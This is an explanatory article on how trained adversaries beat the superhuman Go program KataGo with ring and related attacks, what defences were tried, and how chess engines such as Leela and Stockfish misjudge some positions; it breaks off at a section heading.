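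He was over 70% confident that something like this is happening, and he expected the combination of convolution and rare data to be the main reason even if the details were wrong.

### Liberties that matter in a fight, and eyes

Literal liberties are a simplification. In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an early-2023 study of Leela Zero's network, Wu argues that a strong network probably tracks something closer to what expert players count, which is how many moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must connect some stones before safely filling the other. The capture takes three moves, so the group effectively has three liberties. This number can differ from one opposing group to another, and no simple rule gives it exactly.

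Wu also believes, from testing the programs on many positions, that they make the same mistake with eyes, and he recommends that researchers look there first. A group with two or more eyes lives whatever surrounds it, so if the network counts one eye twice around a ring, it should judge the group completely safe. An inflated liberty count has a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties and no eyes can still die if everything around it is alive. Double-counted eyes would therefore more easily explain KataGo's extreme confidence in these games.

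In a later conversation on the podcast All Things Go, which Go Magic adapted as an article, Wu described an error about eyes that can go in the opposite direction, making a living group look dead. The rule of thumb that counts the opponent's points diagonal to an eye fails on a shape called the two-headed dragon, in which a group loops round through two eyes that both look false. The stones beside each eye also connect the long way round, so they always have the other eye as a liberty. The group lives because the opponent can't threaten those stones separately.

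A network that applies the rule of thumb here would rate a living group as dead, whereas double counting makes a dying group look alive. Both mistakes come from judging part of the group locally and missing that the whole forms a ring. Wu seems to have considered both early on, since the first ring positions he wrote for KataGo's training, in December 2022, include some that vary the number of liberties and others that vary the number of eyes that look false but are real.

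### The evidence from KataGo's estimates

KataGo doesn't detect the risk to these rings, since its confidence often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues plotted the error in its estimates over whole games as −ln p, where p is the probability KataGo gave to the actual result. An estimate of 50% scores 0.69 and an estimate of 1% scores 4.6, so confident mistakes score much higher.

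In games that KataGo lost while using 4,096 visits, the error stayed above its usual self-play level until about 40 to 50 moves before the end, when it approached that level. This is compatible with a sudden collapse at the capture, since play often continues long afterwards. In some games the estimate swung wildly before settling. In one, this happened between moves 248 and 272, during a ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a stone.

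The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme. Its network is smaller than KataGo's but has the same general design, so this might suggest that such a network can judge rings properly after enough practice. The adversary had also trained only on games against KataGo, however, and may simply have learned that it usually wins them. Wang and colleagues suspect that it too misjudges some rings, because it sometimes fails to capture one that it could take at once.

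Pairs of nearly identical positions are better evidence that the ring causes the mistake than the confidence curves, which only show how severe it is. Wu compared positions in which one group surrounds another, and found that KataGo made the mistake when the surrounding group linked back to itself. When he opened the ring at one point but kept the inner group trapped, the mistake disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the two groups. A reader had objected that KataGo correctly handles other problems with interior liberties, but those problems contain no large ring.

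Wang and colleagues built similar pairs of boards with even smaller changes. In one pair, they closed or opened a ring by swapping the colours of two adjacent stones. The score, the best next moves, and every group's liberties and true prospects stayed the same, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. In a second pair, from a real game, they changed only one stone, which altered the score by at most one point. These comparisons are the strongest evidence for Wu's hypothesis, because nothing that should matter to a good player changed.

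Leela Zero misjudged Wu's test positions as badly as KataGo did, and it has none of KataGo's hand-coded inputs, so those inputs cannot be the source of the mistake.

### What happens at layer 26

Wang and colleagues used their matched positions to look for the mistake inside the network. They recorded the activations in each main layer, without any tree search, and compared those for the closed ring with those for the open one in the same network. They also compared activations on the same position across nine versions of KataGo from different stages of training. The last two versions had trained on some ring positions.

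The versions hardly differed up to about layer 11. The most recent one then began to diverge, and the gap was pronounced from about layer 16, especially around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels stood out. (A channel is a grid of numbers, one for each point on the board.) These channels differed across the entire board, and the same ones stood out whether the researchers opened the ring or switched to the version that had trained on rings.

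The researchers checked two other cases. When the ring was safe anyway, the same channels still differed, but less strongly. When a near-ring was already broken and the change to the board neither closed it nor affected the game, the unusual pattern disappeared. So the channels respond to something about closed rings, not just to any small change to the board.

It is less clear what that something is. Wang and colleagues say that the channels may not be the root of the problem, since the versions start to diverge several layers earlier. The channels could encode the false safety of the ring. They could also encode who is ahead, which would change across the whole board once an earlier layer had misjudged the group, and would change less if the ring really was safe. The sample also included only a handful of positions. Most importantly, the researchers observed these activations without altering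 them. The analysis therefore identifies a place to investigate but doesn't test whether the network counts liberties more than once as it goes around the ring.

### Mistakes that double counting doesn't explain

Some of KataGo's losses don't fit the simple version of the hypothesis well. In six of the games that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo made its decisive mistake only three moves before the capture. The adversary had time for just two moves, so the ring was probably down to two or three liberties. KataGo's input gives the exact count when it is that low, yet the network still misjudged the group. This suggests that it relies on a broader estimate of safety, perhaps one that includes eyes or the number of moves a capture would realistically take.

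The researchers think that KataGo's network probably also treats a ring with one stone missing as closed, a shape the adversary had sometimes built in the games it lost. Totals that pass only along connected stones couldn't cross the gap. A network that treats stones as connected when they can easily become so might make this mistake, but that explanation goes beyond Wu's account.

The adversary's earlier attacks on KataGo without search showed that large groups without rings can also cause it trouble. Wang and colleagues also constructed an artificial position in which Black wins by connecting a row of separate groups, answering each of White's attempts to cut them. This is trivial for a person, but when KataGo played itself from that position, Black lost 40% of the games. They think KataGo struggles because one mistake anywhere in a long sequence loses the game. Rings therefore seem to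 be an especially bad case of a wider weakness with structures that extend across the board.

### Rare data, convolution or a search that stops too soon

Rarity is part of the explanation. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, describes large-scale fights and unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs. Its main example is Igo Hatsuyōron 120, a famous Go problem whose strange shapes made earlier programs miss many of the key moves. Wu reports that KataGo's estimates for rings changed dramatically within two months after a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games began from ring positions. Such a small addition could hardly have had that effect if dangerous rings had already been common in the training data.

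But rarity alone doesn't explain why the mistake takes this form. An unfamiliar position could also produce an uncertain estimate or errors in random directions. KataGo is confidently wrong, and opening the ring often corrects the error. The two explanations are compatible, since Wu uses the counting method to explain what the mistake is and rarity to explain why it survived training.

Convolution isn't necessary for the weakness to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that a Go program built on a vision transformer, which does not depend on passing information between neighbouring points, also loses to them. KataGo could still be counting in laps, because a different network might fail on rings for a different reason or learn an equally unreliable shortcut. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely shared cause. They also observed that what a network learns about one variety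 of ring doesn't seem to carry over smoothly to others, although people find the varieties about equally easy to handle. A network that had learned to count each liberty once should cope with all of them.

A limited search horizon, the depth beyond which a program doesn't search, explains why search often fails to correct the KataGo network's misjudgment of rings, but not why the network misjudges them. The network makes this mistake even without search, and its estimate changes when the ring opens even though the best moves stay the same. Search depth does affect which traps succeed. In 25 games against KataGo with relatively little search, the last chance to save the game came on average 6.4 moves before the ring could be captured. In 25 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, it came 8.4 moves before, so the traps that beat deeper search had become inescapable earlier.

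### The experiment that is missing

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* shows how to test such an explanation, using Leela Zero and 50 pairs of ladder positions. One position in each pair had a "breaker", a stone in the ladder's path that lets the defender escape. The network's typical probability for the move that continues the ladder was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. The researchers then ran the network on a board without a breaker and copied in activations from the matching board that had one. Copying a single channel in the first five layers (1,805 numbers) produced 79.9% of the full change in probability, measured on a logarithmic scale, compared with 15.7% for the next most influential channel. The network's judgement of ladders therefore depends heavily on that one channel.

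The study used Leela Zero because KataGo is given information about ladders as input, which would have made the question uninteresting. It names the ring attack as a good subject for the same methods, but one group that looked into a problem related to liberty counting didn't get far. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done an equivalent analysis of rings, and in the All Things Go conversation Wu still says people aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

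An equivalent test would copy the values of the unusual channels at layer 26 from a position with an open ring into its closed counterpart. If KataGo's confidence then fell, those channels would be part of the cause or at least transmit it. Testing Wu's hypothesis itself would require finding the running totals in earlier layers and checking whether they grow as they go round the ring. He expects this to be easier with eyes, because a network only has to count them up to two.

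## Do more search, more training or a different architecture remove the weakness?

Researchers have tested three ways to stop KataGo from losing to rings, none of which requires knowing exactly why it misjudges them. More search might reveal the danger in time, training on ring positions might correct the network's estimates, and a network without convolution might not learn the mistake. Most of these changes help, but every defended program they tested still lost many games to a newly trained adversary.

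### More search

Letting KataGo search more is the simplest remedy, because it requires no new training. The original ring adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of the two higher settings, so the difference between those two results could be chance, but the overall decline is clear.

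This is a small gain for such a large amount of search. Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. ELF OpenGo used about a hundredth as much search in its games against professionals.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits, and more search didn't help it, so it doesn't win by calculating further ahead than KataGo. But KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, so Wang and colleagues consider search a valid way to improve robustness, though not enough by itself.

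### Training on ring positions

KataGo's developers began training against the attack in mid-December 2022. They wrote out positions in which the adversary's plan was already under way, and started 0.08% of self-play games from them. KataGo then played both sides, and the results gradually corrected the network's estimates. When online players found other kinds of ring, the developers added those too and raised the share to a few tenths of a percent, keeping it small to preserve KataGo's strength in normal games.

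The original adversary soon stopped winning reliably. Against a KataGo network from May 2023, it won none of 50 games when KataGo used 32 visits, and 119 of 2,050 when KataGo hardly searched. But the adversary's weights had stayed fixed while KataGo's changed. When Wang and colleagues resumed its training against the newer networks, it began to win again by capturing rings of stones in a slightly different way. Tseng and colleagues did the same with two later networks.

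| KataGo network | Adversary's additional training (GPU-days) | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring training | 2,223 (from random weights) | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

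Each of the last three rows has a different adversary, so the rising win rates don't show that KataGo became easier to beat. The adversary trained against the December 2023 network had settled on a narrow plan that was hard to improve, which Tseng and colleagues attribute partly to chance. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network beat the December 2023 network more often than that one did, winning 35% of games instead of 27% when the network used 65,536 visits. But the table shows that 17 months of training on ring positions had not removed the weakness.

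The developers can quickly stop any particular adversary. In February 2024, they added positions from the adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network to the training data. By May, that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, a faster drop than after the first ring positions were added. Tseng and colleagues then needed only 293 GPU-days to train the adversary that beat the May 2024 network. This was less than 1% of the computation used to train that network, although the adversary built on more than 3,000 GPU-days of earlier attacks. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training it.

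Ring training did restrict what an adversary could do. The original adversary varied the shape of its rings, but the one trained against the December 2023 network nearly always built the same shape inside them, perhaps because few others still worked. In the sample games on *Adversarial policies in Go*, FAR AI's site of game records, this adversary either captures the ring and beats KataGo at 65,536 visits by 115 to 134 points, or fails to capture it and loses by 183 to 282.

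Pelrine, the Go expert who had beaten the earlier programs without computer help, found this plan hard to copy and needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the danger. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network uses a larger, oblong ring, and its plan was much easier to copy. Pelrine used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

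### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, when 64 visits are enough to make this network superhuman. Training this adversary took about 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

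The new adversary wins by getting KataGo to give away two stones. The trick works as follows:

- KataGo has a single stone that is in danger. It adds a second stone next to it, which saves neither.
- The adversary captures both stones with one move.
- KataGo could normally capture the adversary's stone in return. But this would restore the board as it was before KataGo added the second stone, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier board.
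- Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life, and KataGo loses a large area.

This mistake is strange because KataGo trained under the rule against repetition, and its network's input marks the moves that the rule currently forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would have gained nothing.

One likely reason the input doesn't prevent the mistake is that it describes only the current board. When KataGo decides whether to add the second stone, the recapture isn't yet possible, so the input has nothing to mark. The network has to foresee that the rule will matter two moves later. A search that goes a few moves deeper can discover the problem because it reaches a position where the recapture is illegal.

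The results fit this explanation, since the adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo uses more than about 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the gift against KataGo without search but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits. He suggests that the attack works only if KataGo searches enough to rate the gift highly but not enough to find what follows. With rings, the adversary can delay the capture to defeat a deeper search, whereas the gift always goes wrong after the same small number of moves.

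The adversary is also highly specialised. It won no games against the original 2022 network, even at four visits. But Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. They probably share the weakness, but the adversary has learned to create these positions only against the network it trained on. After the developers added examples to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

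### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers were responding to attacks as people found them. Tseng and colleagues automated this process to see whether the attacks would eventually run out. They started with the original 2022 network and the original ring adversary, and repeated two steps for nine rounds:

1. They trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped improving. It played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself, to keep it good at ordinary Go.
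2. They froze the improved KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it.

This exposed KataGo to far more adversarial play than the official training did, and nobody had to write positions by hand. However, KataGo became somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final network was still clearly superhuman, but it was about 107 rating points weaker than the starting network and lost 66% of games against it.

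The nine defensive steps took 282 GPU-days in total, while the nine attacking steps took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, and it continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. However, it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play terrible Go.

The ninth adversary still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 512. Its training, including the original adversary and all nine rounds, took 26% as much computation as the defended network's. It also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

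All nine adversaries captured rings. They differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was large in some rounds and tiny in others, and sometimes involved one or more kos. A person can counter all of them by capturing the inner group first, since it has few liberties.

The researchers also tested the final network against an adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds. They started from the early version that hadn't yet learned to use rings and trained it for a total of 1,401 GPU-days, about 5% of the defended network's computation. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits.

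This became known as the atari attack because the adversary leaves many of its own stones one move from capture. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a gap of two points between them, so if the opponent plays at one point, the owner can play at the other and stay connected. The shape is normally strong, but once the adversary has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split a joint. KataGo connects as usual, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary then captures the whole ring. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari.

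In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, FAR AI's summary of these experiments, a reader suggested that the gift and atari attacks might work by delaying the disaster past KataGo's search horizon. Wu replied that the atari attack is still an attack on rings, and that which variant an adversary happens to find probably doesn't mean much.

More search did work against the atari adversary, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, and against another new adversary, whose win rate fell from 91% at 512 visits to 5% at 4,096. These failures are only weak evidence that the network is safe at high visits, because the ninth adversary succeeded there. Training progress is also hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned a strategy that worked against deep search. The starting point matters too, since an adversary that began as a copy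 of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps.

### Replacing the convolutional network

To test whether convolution causes the weakness, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets each patch exchange information with every other patch in a single layer. They trained it by self-play from random weights, without any games by convolutional programs.

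The 16-layer program took 563 GPU-days to train. It was weaker than a convolutional program with the same computing budget, but it reached roughly the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits and was probably superhuman at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying an opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger. Its training had not included the special positions that KataGo's developers added for that opening.

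The transformer-based program was also vulnerable to rings. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, a new version of the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine found this program easier to beat with a ring than any other defended program.

Sixteen layers might be too few for such a network to analyse a full-sized board, but that doesn't seem to be the main problem, because the adversary also won on 13-by-13 boards. Tseng and colleagues constructed a ring on an 11-by-11 board that the program misjudged at 512 visits, giving White a 79.9% chance in a position that Black was winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right. More search also fixed the error in this case, as the program judged the ring correctly at 2,048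 visits.

The researchers trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger at ordinary Go. The transformer reached a somewhat higher level before this happened, so it may be slightly more robust than a convolutional network of equal strength.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) reports a more encouraging result. It compares a purely convolutional network of ten blocks with one in which transformer blocks replace three of the ten. Games started from 24 positions in which the original adversary had already set up a ring, and each position was played 30 times. The adversary won 70% of games against the convolutional network but only 24% against the mixed one. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play and better at recognising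 whether a ladder would work.

This shows that transformer blocks can improve a network's judgement of rings. It doesn't show that the network is robust, because Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the adversary, and KataGo's networks also did well against old adversaries. The mixed network still judged rings poorly on average. Its mean squared error in predicting who would own the ring was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional network. Each point's true value is 1 or −1, so always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

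Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, but the experiment suggests it isn't the only cause. Ju and colleagues trained their full-board Go networks on a million human games, where dangerous rings are also rare, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings. However, a small network may fail for reasons that don't apply to KataGo.

### Which kinds of robustness improved

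The defences did better on some of Tseng and colleagues' three definitions of robustness than on others.

None of the defended programs is *human-robust*, because an amateur could have saved almost any of the lost games by capturing the group inside the ring or not giving away the two stones. In the exact test, an all-knowing observer picks a few moments at which a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The person gets no hints and must choose better moves consistently and on purpose, so beginners who save a group by accident don't count.

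*Training-compute robustness* is the least compute needed to train an adversary that beats the program while searching no more per move than the program does. Experiments can only put an upper bound on this amount, because nobody can try every training method. For a 50% win rate, it is at most the compute used to train the program, since a copy of the program would win half its games.

The defences improved this kind of robustness, at least when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues' estimate of the computation used to train KataGo is higher than the earlier one. By their estimate, the original adversary used 10% as much computation as the undefended network and won 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary used 26% and won 59%. Against KataGo's official networks, the adversaries' total training rose from 2,223 GPU-days to between 3,378 and 4,476, for lower win rates. But an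 attacker who can download an earlier adversary doesn't have to repeat all that training. When KataGo searched less, the nine rounds had little effect on how much computation an attack needed. The atari adversary was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after just 500 GPU-days.

Tseng and colleagues tested *inference-compute robustness* by giving a program more search and comparing how quickly it improved against an adversary and against a copy of itself whose search stayed fixed. A program fails the test if it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy. All the defended programs failed against their strongest adversaries but passed against some others, including the gift and atari adversaries.

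Training and search work better together than separately. With a million visits, the undefended network still lost 82% of its games. With about a fifteenth as much search, the December 2023 network lost 27% and the final network from the nine rounds lost 42%, even though each faced an adversary trained to beat it.

### Remedies from other games

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. The obstacle is the compute needed to find enough attacks. To reduce it, they suggest searching for harmful changes to a network's activations instead of training an opponent through millions of complete games.

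Outside Go, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations an agent handles badly. It keeps a varied collection of such situations and alters them to find new ones, so it doesn't need to train an adversary. This could supply many test positions with little computation. But as with the altered boards of Lan and colleagues, someone would still have to check whether an opponent could create those positions in a real game.

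Other proposals replace ordinary self-play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a population of players. It calculates an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new player to beat that mixture, adds it to the population and repeats. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also trained within a league of different opponents. If one player discovered the ring attack, the others would have to learn to defend against it.

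Training against a population of players can remove the weakness only if one of them discovers it. Wang and colleagues needed over 2,000 GPU-days to train a successful ring adversary against a single program with fixed weights. An adversary that has to beat a mixture of players would probably need at least as much, so a population could easily miss the weakness that self-play missed.

Methods designed to find a Nash equilibrium directly have done well in games with hidden information. Counterfactual regret minimisation repeatedly shifts a strategy towards actions that would have done better. Programs that use it have beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to games with very many states. DeepNash, another DeepMind program, approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, whose game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go. This suggests that the approach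 might be feasible for Go, but it wouldn't guarantee robustness, since idealised self-play also converges to an equilibrium and KataGo still has these weaknesses. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, but it is meant for cooperative games and amounts to ordinary adversarial training in a game like Go.

A program could also keep learning while people use it, instead of playing with fixed weights, which would make the same trick less likely to keep working. Tseng and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test it.

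### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed since these experiments. Its developers began releasing larger convolutional networks in May 2024, and a major release in 2026 added support for transformers, which they describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues tested neither kind of network, and their own transformer was weaker than comparable convolutional networks, so their results may not apply to KataGo's newer networks.

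Even in ordinary play, KataGo's lead over the best humans is limited. In 2026, the top professional Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap, apparently without using a ring attack.

In the conversation adapted by Go Magic, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a neural network reliably robust to such positions. Go Magic dates the conversation to 23 March 2026, but the recording may be somewhat older, since the host refers to the original research as a year or two old.

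His explanation is that there are too many cases to cover with examples. Even in an ordinary race to capture, the outcome can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are and whether there is a ko, and sometimes three or four groups are involved. A ring adds more possibilities, so a network can get most cases right and still fail when the ring is large enough and the details combine in an unfamiliar way.

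Wu had a similar experience with 9-by-9 boards. He spent several months training a network for them, including on many positions that KataGo had misjudged, and used it to build a book of openings. The network improved a lot, but many of its evaluations remained doubtful. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most of the lines considered draws are still considered draws after further analysis, but the evaluations of some other variations have changed a lot.

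## Do superhuman chess engines have similar blind spots?

Chess engines also misjudge some positions that an amateur can assess correctly, but no one appears to have published a study in which a trained adversary reliably beats one at full strength. Most of the evidence concerns three programs. AlphaZero learned chess by the same self-play method it used for Go. Leela Chess Zero ("Leela" in this section, but unrelated to the Go program Leela Zero in what it plays) is an open-source engine with the same design as AlphaZero. Stockfish, also open-source, uses a different kind of search that evaluates far more positions, each less precisely.

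### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that a player has to work out from the board, including whether a pawn is pinned to the king, whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, and the parts of Stockfish's older hand-written evaluation, such as king safety. Finding the pieces in the network's activations would prove nothing, because it receives the whole board as input. The researchers computed each concept with ordinary code for positions from human games, then trained linear probes to predict it from each layer of the network.

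The probes read many of these concepts accurately, though not perfectly. They generally did much worse on the raw input and on an untrained network, so training had made the information easier to read. For many concepts, accuracy rose quickly after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the network's layers, it levelled off about halfway through. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's value estimates with a formula that used only the difference between the two players' counts of each type of piece. By about 128,000 steps, the formula's weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

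Some of what AlphaZero's network has learned seems to go beyond human chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in the network's activations that separate the line AlphaZero's search selects from the lines it rejects. They kept the patterns that helped another network learn and that seemed specific to AlphaZero's own games. In one example, AlphaZero retreats its queen from an attack on the enemy king to regroup on the other side of the board, although most players would continue the attack. Four top grandmasters studied such examples and then chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before.

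McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes show correlation only. The evidence that a chess network uses such information comes from Leela.

### Looking ahead without a search

Leela's search generates future positions explicitly. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether its policy network also represents future moves when it evaluates a position just once. The network is strong even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess server Lichess. It is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can look for a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

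The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each has a single winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move. They report three results:

- **Copied activations.** They altered the board slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, and copied activations from the altered board into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, doing this on the third move's square reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged only 0.55.
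- **A single connection.** One component in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that one number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.
- **A probe.** A simple probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

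The first two results come from interventions, so they are stronger evidence than the analysis of KataGo's layer 26. They show that Leela's choice of move depends on information about a future position. But the researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they examined only one line of play in each.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis of the network to the fifth and seventh moves and found that its look-ahead also covers alternative lines. The signal for the seventh move was weak. The results also varied greatly with the type of position, such as whether checkmate was near and whether successive moves landed on the same square. This variation makes the look-ahead less like a general method.

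### Correct moves that later layers override

Even when this look-ahead works, the network may choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the output stage of Leela's policy network to the activations at each intermediate layer. This showed which move the network would choose if processing stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final layer didn't. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

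When the experiments of Jenner and colleagues were repeated on the forgotten puzzles, the network still represented the future moves, and those representations still affected the probability of the correct move. Leela's value network also rated the correct move above the chosen one in 97% of cases. So the policy network ranked another move first even though both the internal representations and the value network contained the right information.

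In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chooses a quiet move instead. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king over moves that attack. Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that it had missed before and failed 129 that it had solved before.

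This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that the change simply undoes an override, because the changed network also solved about a third of the ordinary puzzles that no layer had solved before. Making the network more aggressive may just help with puzzles, which reward aggression.

The training objective doesn't seem to be the problem. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. Training on these positions would have corrected the network, but they had probably never come up in training, much like KataGo's rings. The full engine also finds the correct moves with enough search, but it needs more than it would with the policy from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, though, the last layer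 helps.

### Checking an engine against itself

It is hard to prove that a superhuman engine has misjudged a position when no human can judge it better. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, avoid this problem by comparing positions whose true values must be equal. If the engine gives them very different values, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. They used four checks:

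- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- **Board transformations.** Without pawns or the right to castle, chess has no preferred direction, so rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't matter.
- **Position mirroring.** Swapping the two players' positions and whose turn it is should leave the evaluation the same from the mover's point of view.
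- **Recommended moves.** Playing the engine's own best move should leave the evaluation about the same, since the evaluation already assumes best play.

Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The researchers gave it 400 visits per position, which is enough for superhuman play. They took 400,000 middle-game positions from master games. For the board transformations, they generated 200,000 random positions without pawns, because such positions are rare in real games. The table gives the share of positions in which Leela's evaluation changed by more than each amount.

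| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

A change of 0.5 equals the difference between an even position and one where the player is halfway to a certain win. A change of this size occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 transformed positions. A novice who can't tell who is winning can still verify these errors, because turning the board around obviously doesn't change the game.

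Some of the checks are harder to pass than others. Mirroring may produce so few failures because of how Leela encodes the board. Jenner and colleagues explain that the input to the network they studied always shows the position from the perspective of the player to move, so the network doesn't have to learn this symmetry. Such a network must learn rotations and reflections from games in which pawnless positions are uncommon. Small changes in evaluation after a recommended move are to be expected, because the outcome becomes more certain as the game goes on.

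However, a large change in an engine's evaluation after its recommended move can expose a serious blunder. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could force checkmate.

More search reduces such failures, but slowly. When Fluri and colleagues increased Leela's search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 visits, failures on the recommended-move check fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the change in evaluation. The first few hundred visits matter much more. With a single visit, 3.2% of evaluations changed by more than 0.5, about a hundred times the rate at 400 visits.

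The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which starts with random boards, keeps those on which Leela is most inconsistent, and repeatedly combines and alters them. With Leela at 1,600 visits, it found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did among the same number of positions. It found fewer small ones because it was optimising for size. This illustrates the gap between average and worst case, although the algorithm could place pieces anywhere, as Lan and colleagues did in Go, so no opponent had to reach these boards by playing against Leela.

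Stockfish fails the same checks. With its neural network, version 15.1 changed its evaluation by more than 0.5 in 1.8% of the transformed positions and in about 1% of positions on each of the other three checks. These rates are far higher than Leela's but not directly comparable, because Stockfish reports a certain win once its advantage is large enough, whereas Leela does so only when it has found a forced checkmate. The same disagreement can therefore look larger in Stockfish.

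Stockfish's old hand-written evaluation was more consistent than its neural network when each version had enough search to match Leela's strength, but the old version needed about 50 times as much search to get there. When Fluri and colleagues gave both versions the same amount of search, the old one was about as inconsistent as the neural network, or more so. They take this as slight evidence that search matters more for consistency than a well-trained evaluation does.

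### Fortresses and the Penrose position

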